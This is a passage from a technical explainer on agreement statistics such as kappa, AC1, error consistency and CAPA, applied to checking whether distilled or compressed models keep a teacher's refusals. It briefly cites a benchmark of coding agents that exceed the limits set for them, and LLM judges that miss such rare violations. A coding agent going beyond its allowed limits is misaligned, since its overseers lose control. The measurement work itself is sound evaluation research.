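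Positive agreement also helps to explain kappa's first paradox. In terms of the four counts,

kappa = 2(ad − bc) / [(a + b)(b + d) + (a + c)(c + d)]

If d, the number of prompts that both models answer, grows while the other counts stay fixed, kappa approaches 2a / (2a + b + c), which is positive agreement. Kappa is 0.12 and positive agreement is 0.13 for Student A, and they are 0.59 and 0.61 for Student B. So when refusals are rare, a low kappa beside high raw agreement is hardly paradoxical, because it mainly reflects poor agreement about refusals.

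Because the two measures match so closely, positive agreement also shares some of kappa's weaknesses. In the earlier test set, with 100 harmful prompts in 10,000, one student refused 95 harmful prompts and 495 harmless ones, while another refused 15 harmful prompts and no harmless ones. Both had a kappa of 0.26. Their positive agreement with the human reviewers is 0.28 and 0.26, so it barely separates the student that refuses too many harmless prompts from the more dangerous one, which failed to refuse 85 harmful prompts.

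Youden's J does separate them. William Youden proposed it in 1950 for rating diagnostic tests, and some researchers now use it to choose LLM judges. It needs a reference, which here can be the teacher or the human reviewers:

J = true positive rate − false positive rate

The student that refuses too much has a J of 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90, and the student that misses 85 of the 100 harmful prompts has a J of 0.15. A student that refuses nothing or everything has a J of zero. Balanced accuracy is the average of the true positive and true negative rates. It equals (1 + J) / 2, so it gives the same information as J on a different scale, and a student that never refuses scores 50%.

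Unlike kappa, J stays stable as harmful prompts become rarer. It remains 0.90 for the earlier student whose kappa fell from 0.90 to 0.26. But J can also be high for a student that refuses too much. Student B has a J of 0.97, although the teacher answered 260 of the 460 prompts that Student B refused. Those 260 are only 2.7% of the 9,800 prompts that the teacher answered. Missing two of the teacher's 200 refusals lowers J as much as adding 98 unnecessary ones. That ratio may be sensible for requests about weapons, but it follows from the sizes of the two groups and nobody chose it for that purpose.

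The Matthews correlation, which the biochemist Brian Matthews introduced in 1975 to assess predictions of protein structure, gives more weight to such extra refusals:

Matthews correlation = (ad − bc) / √[(a + b)(a + c)(b + d)(c + d)]

The Matthews correlation is the ordinary correlation between the two models' decisions, coded as zeros and ones. When it is positive, it equals the geometric mean of two versions of J, one with the teacher as the reference and one with the student. For Student B these are 0.97 and 0.43, so the Matthews correlation is 0.65. The 0.43 is low because the teacher refused fewer than half of the prompts that Student B refused. For a student that never refuses, the formula gives zero divided by zero. Some software reports this as zero, so a reader needs the four counts to recognize this case.

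### The three students compared

The table applies each measure to the three students, with the teacher as the reference where the measure needs one.

| Measure | Student A | Student B | Student C | Best student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Raw agreement** | 97.4% | 97.4% | 98.0% | C |
| **PABAK** | 0.948 | 0.948 | 0.960 | C |
| **AC1** | 0.973 | 0.972 | 0.980 | C |
| **Negative agreement** | 0.987 | 0.987 | 0.990 | C |
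| **Kappa** | 0.12 | 0.59 | 0 | B |
| **Scott's pi** | 0.12 | 0.59 | −0.01 | B |
| **Positive agreement** | 0.13 | 0.61 | 0 | B |
| **Youden's J** | 0.09 | 0.97 | 0 | B |
| **Balanced accuracy** | 0.55 | 0.99 | 0.50 | B |
| **Matthews correlation** | 0.13 | 0.65 | undefined | B |

PABAK and AC1 remove the paradox by returning a value close to the raw agreement, so they bring back the problem that kappa was meant to solve. Both rank Student C first, although it refuses none of the prompts that the teacher refuses. AC1 ranks Student B last. Students A and B have the same raw agreement, but Student B refuses more often, which raises AC1's chance term and slightly lowers the coefficient. Negative agreement alone is just as uninformative, which is why Cicchetti and Feinstein wanted positive and negative agreement reported together.

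Real ratings from eye examinations of dogs show the same thing. For the left eyes, Kowalska and colleagues report a PABAK of 0.77, although the two specialists agreed on only one severe case and their agreement on the severe label alone was 0.22. For the right eyes, where they agreed on six severe cases, PABAK was 0.96 and agreement on the severe label was 0.92. A breeder who relied on PABAK would think the left-eye examinations fairly dependable, even though the specialists almost never agreed on which dogs to exclude. Kowalska and colleagues present PABAK as an aid to interpreting kappa and advise against substituting it for kappa.

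They also recommend maximum kappa, the highest value that kappa could take if each rater's label rates stayed the same. Student B's maximum kappa is 0.59, the same as its actual kappa, so it falls short of 1 only because it refuses more often than the teacher. Student A could have reached 0.66 with its 100 refusals but reached only 0.12, because most of them were on the wrong prompts.

### The dispute over AC1

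AC1's supporters reasonably object that kappa treats expert raters as if they were always guessing. According to *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1* (Wongpakaran, Wongpakaran and colleagues, 2013), Gwet holds that chance agreement should never exceed 50%, whereas kappa's estimate of it can range from 0 to 100%.

The study, which Gwet co-authored, compared the coefficients on diagnoses of personality disorders. Pairs of raters, mostly psychiatrists, assessed 67 patients, and the analysis covered the four pairs that had assessed the most patients. Raw agreement averaged 97%. Kappa ranged from 0 to 1, and AC1 from 0.75 to 1. In four of the comparisons, one rater diagnosed the disorder in a single patient and the other in none. Kappa was 0 in all four, and AC1 was 0.86 or 0.89.

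These pairs had seen only eight or ten patients. If the second rater had agreed about that one patient, kappa would have been one instead of zero, and it is a poor summary when it depends so heavily on a single patient. Menzner and Leidner also cite simulations in which AC1 often varied less from sample to sample than several versions of kappa, which is a fair point in its favour. But an AC1 of 0.89 suggests that the raters could identify the disorder reliably, and the data contain no evidence of this because the two raters never diagnosed the same patient in any of these four comparisons.

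Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017), in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, go further and suggest that AC1 might always be appropriate. They asked three evaluators to classify 57 clinical trials. One question was whether a trial had assigned treatments at random to individuals or whole communities. On this question, kappa was 0.04 and AC1 was 0.88. Zec and colleagues treat the low kappa as an artefact, because all three evaluators agreed on 84% of the trials (pairs agreed on 89% on average).

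Zec and colleagues' own counts suggest that the evaluators had almost no agreement about which trials were randomised by community. The three evaluators used the "community" label four times, never, and six times. Since they were unanimous on 48 trials, the ten uses must be spread over the other nine, which means that only one trial received the label from two evaluators. On another question, about trial design, kappa was 0.23 and AC1 was 0.78. The low kappa was a fair description of the evaluators' performance, since Zec and colleagues acknowledge that they lacked the expertise to recognise the less common designs.

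Vach and Gerke's main objection is to AC1's chance term, 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of cases to which each rater gives the label. If the two raters label independently, this is the probability that they *disagree*, because the first says yes and the second no with probability p(1 − p), and the reverse is equally likely. AC1 therefore compares observed agreement with expected disagreement, which Vach and Gerke find counterintuitive. As one label comes to dominate, expected disagreement falls towards zero, so at a fixed level of raw agreement AC1 rises, whereas kappa falls.

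In one example, two raters each give the same label to 90% of cases and agree on 80%, the lowest agreement possible at those rates. Kappa is −0.11, but AC1 is 0.76. The gap widens when one label is rarer. The student described earlier, which refused 200 prompts, none of which the teacher refused, has a kappa of −0.02 and an AC1 of 0.96. Two models that each independently refused a random 2% of prompts would also have an AC1 of 0.96, and a PABAK of 0.92.

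Vach and Gerke also reject the claim that AC1 is less biased than kappa. Gwet compared both coefficients with a "true" value that he had defined within the framework used to derive AC1, so AC1 predictably came closer. They object to describing AC1 values with verbal scales made for kappa, as Wongpakaran and colleagues did, because AC1 is nearly always higher. But they leave open a separate role for AC1, with its own scale.

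The weakest step in AC1's derivation is the assumption that the mix of labels can be used to infer how often the raters guess. Suppose that a teacher and a student refuse the same half of a test set. The formula gives a 100% probability that at least one of them guessed, although they never disagreed. If both refuse 1% of prompts, the probability is only about 4%, even if they guess on precisely the difficult requests that might call for a refusal. AC1 may suit a study in which the common label is the easy one and the rare label matters little. Its stability is a disadvantage for detecting rare failures, because the score barely changes when they occur.

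The same is true of the B-statistic, which Shankar and Bangdiwala recommend over kappa, PABAK and AC1 after comparing them on 14 invented tables. Bangdiwala had devised the statistic himself in the 1980s. It comes from a chart with one rectangle for each label, whose sides are the numbers of times the two raters used that label. Inside each rectangle is a shaded square for the cases on which they agreed. B is the shaded area divided by the total area of the rectangles:

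B = (a² + d²) / [(a + b)(a + c) + (c + d)(b + d)]

Shankar and Bangdiwala prefer B largely because it stays near the raw agreement when one label dominates. In the table where their raters never agree on a negative and kappa is −0.05, B is 0.895. For Students A, B and C it is 0.974, 0.973 and 0.980, which ranks them in the same order as AC1 does. Squaring the counts makes rare labels even harder to see, since a label that both raters give to 2% of cases takes up only 0.04% of the chart. They advise readers to look at the chart as well as the number, but on a chart ten centimetres wide that label's rectangle would be two millimetres across.

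### Where AI researchers have replaced kappa

Researchers who evaluate AI systems have taken up this dispute from medicine, and they cite imbalanced labels as a reason both to use kappa and to avoid it. *Query-Document Dense Vectors for LLM Relevance Judgment Bias Analysis* (2026) studies language models that judge whether a document is relevant to a search. It uses AC1 because kappa collapses when the labels are imbalanced. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) tests LLM judges on conversations with users who show signs of psychosis. It uses kappa on the ground that kappa is robust to imbalance, and reports values of 0.56 to 0.75 for three judges.

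Whether PABAK or AC1 is acceptable depends on how much agreement about the common label is worth. Menzner and Leidner give the example of engineers who tick possible defects on an aircraft inspection list. Nearly every box should stay empty, and when two engineers both leave a box empty, their agreement is useful if they really checked. Menzner and Leidner contrast this with a drawing that looks like either a rabbit or a duck. Viewers may disagree about which animal it shows, but they all agree that it doesn't show an elephant. Adding more absent animals to the list of possible answers raises agreement without improving anyone's judgement of the drawing. Adding recipe requests to a test of refusals raises agreement in much the same way.

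*RupeeBias* (Nair, Talaviya and colleagues, 2026) makes reasonable use of PABAK. It tests whether language models give different salary and pricing advice to Indian users from different groups. Two bilingual speakers checked that the Hinglish (mixed Hindi and English) prompts were natural and meant the same as the English ones. PABAK was between 0.97 and 1.00, and the checkers discussed any disagreements. Nearly all the items were acceptable, and an occasional clumsy sentence would do little harm. In such a case, raw agreement would be just as good and easier to understand.

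*Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (Zhao, Wang and Chen, 2026) reports an AC1 that is also defensible but supports less than it seems to. The researchers wanted pairs of equally good answers to test whether LLM judges would favour the one with citations. Two people checked 200 pairs and agreed on 92%, with an AC1 of 0.918. Both called 183 pairs equivalent, which is good evidence that most of the 200 were. However, they agreed on only one of the 17 pairs that at least one of them considered unequal, so the check gives almost no evidence that they could recognise an unequal pair, and it would be wrong to cite the 0.918 as if it did.

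AC1 is harder to defend when the rare label is the reason for the study. In web search, for example, relevant documents are rare, and the whole purpose is to find them. Legal citations raise a similar problem. In *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026), three legal analysts judged whether citations supported the arguments they appeared in. On ten citations from one dataset, AC1 was 0.85 and Fleiss's kappa, a version of pi for several raters, was −0.07. These values can only arise if all three analysts gave the common label to eight citations and only one analyst gave the rare label to each of the other two. Unlike a change of coefficient, a larger sample with more examples of the rare label would settle whether the analysts can recognise it.

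The clearest example of high agreement hiding failures comes from a simulator that trains lawyers to question witnesses. *Reading Between The Lines* (Vetticaden, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) used an LLM judge to decide whether a cooperative simulated witness responded as intended when pressed to accept personal blame. The paper compared the judge with human raters on 48 responses and reported strong agreement, with a PABAK of 0.75 and an AC1 of 0.86. The human raters had marked six of the responses as failures, and the judge passed all six. A PABAK of 0.75 means there were no other disagreements, so the judge passed every response, as Student C did, and its kappa is zero.

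Vetticaden and colleagues reviewed the six cases and found that the judge had followed the literal wording of the rule. The people may have been too strict, or the rule may have missed what they cared about. Either way, the check had not shown that the judge could detect a failure. This was hard to notice because the researchers counted a PABAK of at least 0.70 as strong. For two labels, that means raw agreement of at least 85%, which a judge that passes everything will reach whenever people fail 15% of responses or fewer.

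A low kappa, by contrast, can help researchers find a fault. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) tests whether coding agents stay within the limits set for them and compares LLM judges with human annotators on several kinds of violation. One judge, Gemini 3 Flash, had a kappa of 0.85 for violations involving reading files but slightly below zero for two other kinds. The researchers attribute the low values to the rarity of violations. They also read the judges' reasoning and found that most disagreements came from runs with exceptionally long logs, where they suspect the judges lost track of how much the agent had used. An AC1 near one would have given them little reason to look for this weakness.

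Menzner and Leidner advise researchers to choose their main coefficient before they see the results, and to report it with raw agreement, the rate of each label and at least one alternative coefficient. Choosing in advance prevents researchers from trying several coefficients and publishing the most flattering one. With two labels, reporting the four counts is simpler, because readers can calculate every measure in the table from them.

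### When the teacher refuses half the prompts

Much of the dispute disappears on a test set where the teacher refuses exactly half of the prompts, because kappa then equals Youden's J whatever the student's refusal rate. The proof takes three steps.

With the teacher's refusal rate T at one half and the student's rate written S, chance agreement is

Pe = ½ × S + ½ × (1 − S) = ½

The student's rate cancels out. Raw agreement is the average of the student's success on the two halves:

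Po = ½ × true positive rate + ½ × (1 − false positive rate) = ½ + ½ × J

Substituting both into the formula for kappa gives

kappa = (½ + ½ × J − ½) / (1 − ½) = J

PABAK, which is 2Po − 1, also equals J on such a test set. For other values of T, a similar calculation gives

kappa = J × 2T(1 − T) / [T(1 − S) + S(1 − T)]

The fraction measures how far the refusal rates move kappa away from J. For the student with 5% error rates and a test set in which 1% of prompts are harmful, the fraction is 0.29, so a J of 0.90 gives a kappa of 0.26.

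Suppose a developer gives the three students 10,000 new prompts, of which the teacher refuses 5,000, and each student keeps its earlier true positive and false positive rates. Student C now agrees with the teacher on only 50% of prompts, and its kappa and PABAK are both zero. Student B agrees on 98.7%, and both coefficients are 0.97. AC1 also depends on the student's refusal rate, so it need not equal J here, but it is 0.97 for Student B and only 0.20 for Student C. Student C now ranks last on every measure in the table that is defined for it, including raw agreement.

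A balanced test set is therefore a better way than a new coefficient to find out whether a student has inherited a rare behaviour. To estimate agreement in ordinary use, where refusals are still rare, the developer can put the two error rates from the balanced test and the refusal rate expected in practice into the earlier weighted average for raw agreement. The estimate is accurate only if the error rates stay the same in use. If the 5,000 refused prompts are all blunt requests that any model would recognise, the student may refuse them reliably and still answer the subtler requests that the teacher would refuse in use.

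## How much agreement two accurate models show without copying

Rare labels can make raw agreement high but uninformative. Accuracy can too, because two models agree wherever both are right. A student that matches its teacher on 85% of exam questions may have copied the teacher, or both models may have answered most of the questions correctly on their own.

Suppose two models each answer 90% of questions correctly and their errors are independent, so neither is more likely to fail on a question when the other does. Both are right on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of questions and both are wrong on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%. They therefore match on correctness on 82% of questions without any copying. If both models are 95% accurate, the match rate is 90.5%, and at 99% accuracy it is 98%.

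### Error consistency

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, proposed a measure called error consistency that subtracts this effect. For each test case, it uses only whether each model was right or wrong. With A and B for the two accuracies:

observed match = (cases both get right + cases both get wrong) / n

expected match = A × B + (1 − A) × (1 − B)

error consistency = (observed match − expected match) / (1 − expected match)

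This is Cohen's kappa with "right" and "wrong" as the two labels. It is 0 when the models' errors overlap only as much as chance would produce given their accuracies, and 1 when the models fail on exactly the same cases.

When the two models are equally accurate, the formula has a simpler form. Let e be the error rate of each model and f the share of one model's errors that fall on cases the other also gets wrong. Then

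error consistency = (f − e) / (1 − e)

If two models are each 90% accurate and their errors are independent, each model also misses 10% of the questions the other misses (f = 10%), and error consistency is zero. If f is 30%, error consistency is 0.22, although the share of questions that both get right or both get wrong rises only from 82% to 86%.

The same calculation works for safety tests. Suppose a developer sends 1,000 dangerous requests to two models that should refuse them all, and each model complies with 50. If the models fail independently, they would both comply with about two or three of the requests and would agree on 90.5% of the 1,000. If they share 25 failures, they agree on 95% and their error consistency is 0.47. A rise of only 4.5 percentage points in agreement therefore reflects an increase in the share of each model's failures that the other also makes, from one in 20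 to half.

Error consistency also has the same problem as kappa with rare labels, because accurate models make few errors. Two models with 99% accuracy each make ten errors on 1,000 questions, so each error they share raises the score by about 0.1. Geirhos and colleagues therefore advise using tests on which accuracy is neither perfect nor at chance.

### CAPA

Error consistency treats two wrong answers as a match even if the answers differ, and it ignores how confident the models were. For example, two models that give an option 49% and 51% can count as a mismatch, while models that give it 51% and 99% count as a match. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) extended the measure to address both problems in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*.

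Their measure, chance adjusted probabilistic agreement (CAPA), starts from the probabilities that the two models assign to each option of a multiple-choice question. Write P and Q for these probabilities. For each question, multiply P by Q for every option and add up the products. The sum is the probability that the models would give the same answer if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities. The observed agreement is the average over all n questions:

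observed agreement = (1/n) × Σ over questions, Σ over options, P(option) × Q(option)

The chance term needs the correct answers. Let P̄ and Q̄ be the average probability that each model gives to the correct option. An independent pair would both choose the correct option with probability P̄ × Q̄. They would both miss it with probability (1 − P̄) × (1 − Q̄). If a question has m options and the models spread their errors evenly over the m − 1 wrong ones, they pick the same wrong option in one of every m − 1 of those cases. So

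expected agreement = P̄ × Q̄ + (1 − P̄) × (1 − Q̄) / (m − 1)

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

If a developer has only the models' answers, the calculation assigns a probability of one to the chosen option and zero to the others, which makes P̄ and Q̄ the models' accuracies. With two options, CAPA computed this way equals error consistency. For free-text answers, Goel and colleagues drop the second part of the chance term because independent models would hardly ever write the same wrong answer.

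The assumption that errors spread evenly across the wrong options is often false. Many exam questions have one tempting wrong option, and unrelated models will both choose it. CAPA counts this as similarity, which is reasonable for testing whether two models fail together but less so for testing whether one copied the other.

CAPA computed from probabilities is also a poor measure of fidelity. Suppose a teacher gives 0.7 to the correct option and 0.1 to each of three wrong options on every question, and a student gives the same probabilities. The KL divergence is zero, as it should be for a perfect copy. But the observed agreement is 0.49 + 3 × 0.01 = 0.52 and the expected agreement is 0.49 + 0.09 / 3 = 0.52, so CAPA is also zero. Goel and colleagues show that CAPA approaches one only as the models become fully confident. They designed it to study oversight, including whether LLM judges favour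 models similar to themselves, and for that purpose a perfect copy need not score one.

### A pair with less agreement and more shared errors

The table compares two pairs of models on four-option questions, using hard labels. Kappa is calculated on the letters A to D, assuming each model uses each letter equally often.

| | Raw agreement | Agreement expected by CAPA | CAPA | Kappa on the letters |
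|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Two models with 90% accuracy** | 85% | 81.3% | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| **Two models with 60% accuracy** | 60% | 41.3% | 0.32 | 0.47 |

For the 90% pair, expected agreement is 0.81 + 0.01 / 3 = 0.813, so CAPA is 0.037 / 0.187, or 0.20. For the 60% pair, expected agreement is 0.36 + 0.16 / 3 = 0.413, so CAPA is 0.187 / 0.587, or 0.32, which is higher even though this pair's raw agreement is lower.

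The figures in the table also limit how many errors each pair can share. On 1,000 questions, each of the 90% models makes 100 errors, and the other model must also be wrong on between 25 and 50 of those questions. Each of the 60% models makes 400 errors, and the other must also be wrong on between 200 and 400 of those questions. Models that are wrong so often are expected to share some errors, but CAPA already adjusts for this.

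The range for the 60% pair also shows how CAPA differs from error consistency. At one extreme, the models fail on the same 400 questions but never give the same wrong answer, so error consistency is 1 and CAPA is 0.32. At the other, they fail together on 200 questions and always choose the same wrong option, so CAPA is again 0.32 but error consistency is 0.17.

### Why kappa on the answers does not correct for accuracy

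Kappa ranks the two pairs in the opposite order because it doesn't use the correct answers. It estimates chance agreement from how often each model picks A, B, C or D. If both models use the letters equally often, chance agreement is 25%, whether they are right 60% or 90% of the time. Two independent models with 90% accuracy would agree on 81.3% of the questions, and kappa would be 0.75. On the verbal scale from 1977, that is "substantial" agreement, even though the models share only knowledge of the answers.

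Goel and colleagues reject Cohen's kappa here for two reasons. First, it comes from studies of human raters, such as people coding survey answers, where there is often no correct answer and so no accuracy to adjust for. Second, the letters in a multiple-choice test are not real categories. An examiner can shuffle the options without changing the question, so how often a model picks "C" doesn't reflect the content of its answers.

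Error consistency and CAPA keep kappa's formula but change the labels and the chance term. Like kappa, they treat the two raters separately, whereas Scott's pi would average the two accuracies. Averaging suits a study where the raters are interchangeable, but a teacher and a much smaller student are not interchangeable.

Whether to subtract the agreement that comes from accuracy depends on what the developer wants to know. A student that refuses the same dangerous requests as its teacher has behaved well, whatever the cause, and kappa on refusals measures that agreement. But a developer who wants to know whether the student learned its behaviour from this teacher, and so may have learned its faults too, has to subtract the agreement that any competent model would show with the teacher.

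### Unrelated models that fail together

Two models can have an error consistency above zero without copying. Suppose half of a test is so easy that both models always get it right, and on the other half each model is right 80% of the time, independently of the other. Both have 90% accuracy overall, and their error consistency is 0.11 because the same half is harder for both.

The overlap between real models can be far larger. Geirhos and colleagues compared 16 standard image-recognition networks with one another and with people. All the networks were trained on the same large photo collection, ImageNet, but the comparison involved no distillation. On one set of unusual test images, 160 that resembled line drawings, two networks with different designs, one with 121 layers and the other with 18, had an error consistency of 0.79.

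People were less consistent with each other than the networks were. On another set of 1,280 images, which combined the shape of one object with the surface texture of another, ten human observers had an average error consistency of 0.33 with each other. Two networks that the paper examined closely scored 0.71 with each other and about 0.07 with the people. One was an ordinary network and the other was a recurrent network modelled on the primate visual system, but they failed on much the same images.

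The agreement expected if two models made errors independently is too low a baseline for judging imitation. Models trained on similar data can have very similar weaknesses, and a student would probably share many of its teacher's errors even if it had never seen the teacher's outputs. A better baseline is the teacher's measured agreement with a comparable model that wasn't trained on its outputs.

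### The control student

Stanton and colleagues used such a baseline in 2021 and motivated it with three independently trained models whose accuracies are 55%, 75% and 95%. The 55% model can agree with the 95% model on at most 60% of cases, while the 75% model must agree with it on at least 70%. Anyone who took agreement as evidence of distillation would conclude that the 75% model had learned more from the 95% model than the 55% model had, although neither had learned from it.

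The researchers address this by adding a control student. They train one student on the teacher's outputs and another, by the same procedure, on the outputs of a different, independently trained teacher. They then measure how often each student agrees with the original teacher. If the two rates are close, most of the first student's agreement comes from what any student would learn by this procedure rather than from anything specific to its teacher.

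The researchers tested this on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories. The teacher was an ensemble that averaged the predictions of five networks, and the student was a single network of the same kind. They tried many ways of altering the training images to give the student more examples of the teacher's behaviour. The best method reached 86% agreement with the teacher on test images, while simple flips and crops with a higher temperature reached 84.5%. Control students trained to mimic a completely different model often agreed with the teacher nearly as much.

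Most of the 86% was therefore not specific to this teacher. The student may still have learned from distillation, because the control student had a teacher too. If both teachers share a fault, both students can learn it, and the comparison will show no difference. To measure the effect of distillation itself, a developer needs a model trained without any teacher.

### Students that could match their teachers but don't

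The control student shows that agreement can exaggerate imitation. Stanton and colleagues also found that students often imitated their teachers much less completely than the name "distillation" suggests, even when they were large enough to match them. When teacher and student have the same architecture, a perfect copy is possible because the student could have the teacher's own weights. Yet the students in these experiments agreed with their teachers on fewer than 80% of CIFAR-100 test images.

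They ruled out several explanations for the gap between student and teacher. With an ensemble as the teacher, doubling the student's depth raised agreement by only two or three percentage points. The gap also appeared with another network design, on the larger ImageNet dataset, and when classifying film reviews as positive or negative. More training examples slightly improved agreement on the test images but made the teacher harder to match on the training examples.

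Optimisation was the main obstacle. A good solution existed, but ordinary training didn't find it from a random start. In a simplified experiment with a smaller network, the student matched its teacher on 79% of the student's own training images after 300 passes through the data, and on 83% after 5,000 passes, far more than developers normally use. The researchers then started the student from a mixture of random weights and the teacher's final weights. Training still ended in a poor match when a quarter of the mixture came from the teacher, but agreement rose suddenly to nearly 100% when three-eighths did. Starting from the teacher's *initial* weights made no difference.

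Error consistency can be calculated for the film review results because, with only two labels, two models agree whenever they are both right or both wrong. A student of a single network had 80.4% accuracy, its teacher had 79.4%, and they agreed on 86.5% of reviews. Independent models with those accuracies would agree on about 68%, so error consistency is about 0.58. With a five-network ensemble as the teacher, agreement was 90.8% and error consistency was about 0.69. Both values are clearly above chance but below the 0.79 that Geirhos and colleagues found between two networks that had not learned from each other. The tests are too different for a direct comparison, so only a control student on the same reviews could show how much of the 0.58 comes from imitation.

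### Whether higher fidelity means better performance

Research has had conflicting results on the link between how well a student model performs and how well it copies its teacher. Developers usually distil a model to get good performance, and they may treat that performance as a sign of good copying.

In experiments by Stanton and colleagues, the relationship between agreement and accuracy depended on the teacher. When the teacher was a single network of the same design as the student, the student's accuracy fell as agreement rose, as described earlier. When the teacher was an ensemble of three networks, and so more accurate than the student, agreement and accuracy rose together slightly. But the student's accuracy stopped improving at about four networks, while agreement kept rising as more were added.

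Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation*, looked for a link between agreement and performance in language models. They distilled Qwen and LLaMA models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters using three methods, and tested them on 19 tasks. Distillation clearly helped the smallest models. But the rank correlation between a student's performance and its agreement with the teacher was negative on all six sets of mathematics problems, ranging from −0.09 to −0.63, and statistically significant on two. On eight commonsense tests it ranged from −0.32 to 0.21 and was never significant. They also found no significant correlation between a student's performance and how closely the wording of its reasoning overlapped with its teacher's.

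These correlations pool students of different sizes, and Ramesh and colleagues report that size affects both how much a student gains from distillation and how often it agrees with the teacher. The correlations are still good evidence that a developer can't infer fidelity from performance, but pooling makes them much weaker evidence about what would happen if a given student imitated its teacher more closely.

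*Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* suggests the opposite. Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of students with the same design and settings, one on the teacher's probabilities and the other on the correct labels. Their training sets ranged from a small fraction of the teacher's data to all of it. With about a tenth of the CIFAR-100 training images, the label-trained student classified 35% of test images correctly and the distilled student 61%. With all the images, distillation raised accuracy by only two percentage points.

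To compare fidelity with performance, Lanzillotta and colleagues used students with the same design as the teacher and measured how much more the distilled student agreed with the teacher than the label-trained student did. This difference correlated strongly with the gain in accuracy. They conclude that most of the gain is associated with alignment to the teacher, though agreement never came near 100%. They caution that their training settings for one data set were not optimal.

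Part of this correlation follows from arithmetic. The CIFAR-100 teacher was right on roughly 74% of test images. A student that is right on 35% can agree with it on at most 61%, because on at least 39% of the test images the teacher is right and the student is wrong. A student that is right on 61% can agree on up to 86%. Any method that made the student that much more accurate, including training on more labelled images, would probably have raised agreement with the teacher too. Subtracting the label-trained student's agreement doesn't remove this effect, because that student is much less accurate. It would have been useful to report error consistency or CAPA as well.

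The studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. When a student has little data and its teacher had plenty, moving towards the teacher almost always means moving towards the correct answer. A student with the same design and data as its teacher has little to gain, and by copying more exactly it also copies more mistakes. This explains both groups' image experiments. It doesn't fully explain the language-model results, where the teachers were larger than their students. Differences between tasks or training methods may matter more there.

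### Unchanged accuracy and changed answers

Developers also make models cheaper by compressing them directly, without training a student. The most common method is quantization, which stores the model's numbers with fewer bits. As in faithful distillation, the aim is a cheaper model that behaves like the original, and developers often check the result by comparing the two models' accuracy.

Comparing two models' accuracy can miss many differences in their answers. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) compared Llama 2 and Yi chat models, now several generations old, with compressed versions of them. Across six quantization methods and seven tests, accuracy changed by no more than two percentage points, but up to 13.6% of answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. The researchers call these changes flips. Only one method, which kept weights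 at eight bits and activations at 16, produced almost no flips.

Dutta and colleagues use the margin between a model's two most probable options to explain why so many changes cancel out. Compression slightly disturbs the probabilities, which changes the answer only where the margin is narrow, and margins are narrower where the model is wrong. Wrong answers therefore change more often, which offsets the fact that only one of their three alternatives is right, whereas any change to a right answer makes it wrong. For the largest Llama 2 model on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the average margin was 0.76 for right answers and 0.43 for wrong ones. After one form of four-bit quantization, 5.0% of the right answers and 13.2% of the wrong ones changed.

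If a model with these rates of change starts with 600 of 1,000 answers correct, about 30 right answers become wrong. About 53 wrong answers change, and if 40% of those change to the correct option, 21 become right. Accuracy falls by 0.9 percentage points, but 51 answers have switched between right and wrong, and another 32 have changed from one wrong option to another. Dutta and colleagues don't count changes between wrong options. Including them would raise their figures for multiple-choice tests by 20% to 40%.

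The flip rate is one minus the observed match used to calculate error consistency, so it depends on accuracy in the same way. If two unrelated models were each 60% accurate, one would be right and the other wrong on 48% of questions. At 90% accuracy, this would happen on 18%. A flip rate of 13.6% corresponds to an error consistency of 0.72 at 60% accuracy but only 0.24 at 90%. Flips were rarer on easy tests than on hard ones. A low flip rate on an easy test is weak evidence that the compressed model is a faithful copy.

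Flips matter most if they predict changes in the model's ordinary writing. On MMLU, methods with more flips also had a higher KL divergence from the original model, with a rank correlation of 0.98. Dutta and colleagues also gave the models 80 two-part writing and reasoning tasks, graded by GPT-4. The largest Llama 2 model fell from 7.4 out of 10 to about 7.0 after the same four-bit quantization, and a reading of its answers found more mistakes and more ignored instructions. But the middle-sized Llama 2 model rose from 6.5 to 6.8, which the researchers attributed to noise in GPT-4's grading. If noise can produce a change of 0.3, a fall of about 0.4 is not very strong evidence by itself. The researchers describe flips as a warning that behaviour has changed, which may or may not lead to worse performance in use.

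In safety tests, the direction of each flip matters as well as the number of flips. Suppose that compression makes a model comply with 20 dangerous requests it used to refuse, and answer 20 harmless ones it used to refuse by mistake. Its accuracy on the test stays the same, but it refuses 40 fewer prompts. If, instead of answering those harmless requests, it starts to refuse 20 dangerous ones it used to answer, both its accuracy and its refusal rate stay the same.

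## Students that copy their teacher's faults

A control student helps show how much agreement comes from imitation, but imitation is only useful if the teacher behaves well. Suppose a developer sends 1,000 prompts, 100 of them dangerous, to a teacher that refuses 60 of the dangerous ones and answers the other 940 prompts. One student copies the teacher exactly, so raw agreement is 100%, and kappa, PABAK, AC1, positive agreement and Youden's J all equal 1. A second student refuses all 100 dangerous prompts and answers the rest. It agrees with the teacher on 96% of prompts, and its kappa is 0.73. All these measures rank the first student higher, although it complies with 40 dangerous requests and the second complies with none.

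A better teacher-student statistic can't solve this, because all such measures compare the student's outputs with the teacher's, and an exact copy gets a perfect score whatever the teacher does. Even error consistency, which uses the correct answers, equals 1 for such a copy. The developer can find the fault only by comparing the student's outputs with labels from another source. For example, suppose human reviewers want all 100 dangerous prompts refused. Measured against their labels, the true positive rate is 60% for the copy and 100% for the second student.

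Stanton and colleagues found that students usually fall well short of matching even a teacher with the same architecture. In practice, it therefore matters which parts of the teacher's behaviour a student copies.

### Splitting agreement by whether the teacher is right

Mason-Williams and colleagues trained 4,189 models on images, audio and text to study this. In their main experiments, each student had the same design and starting weights as its teacher, so it was large enough to copy the teacher exactly. They set α, the teacher's weight in the training loss, to 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9, and gave the remaining weight to the correct labels. They trained ten students for each teacher at each value of α.

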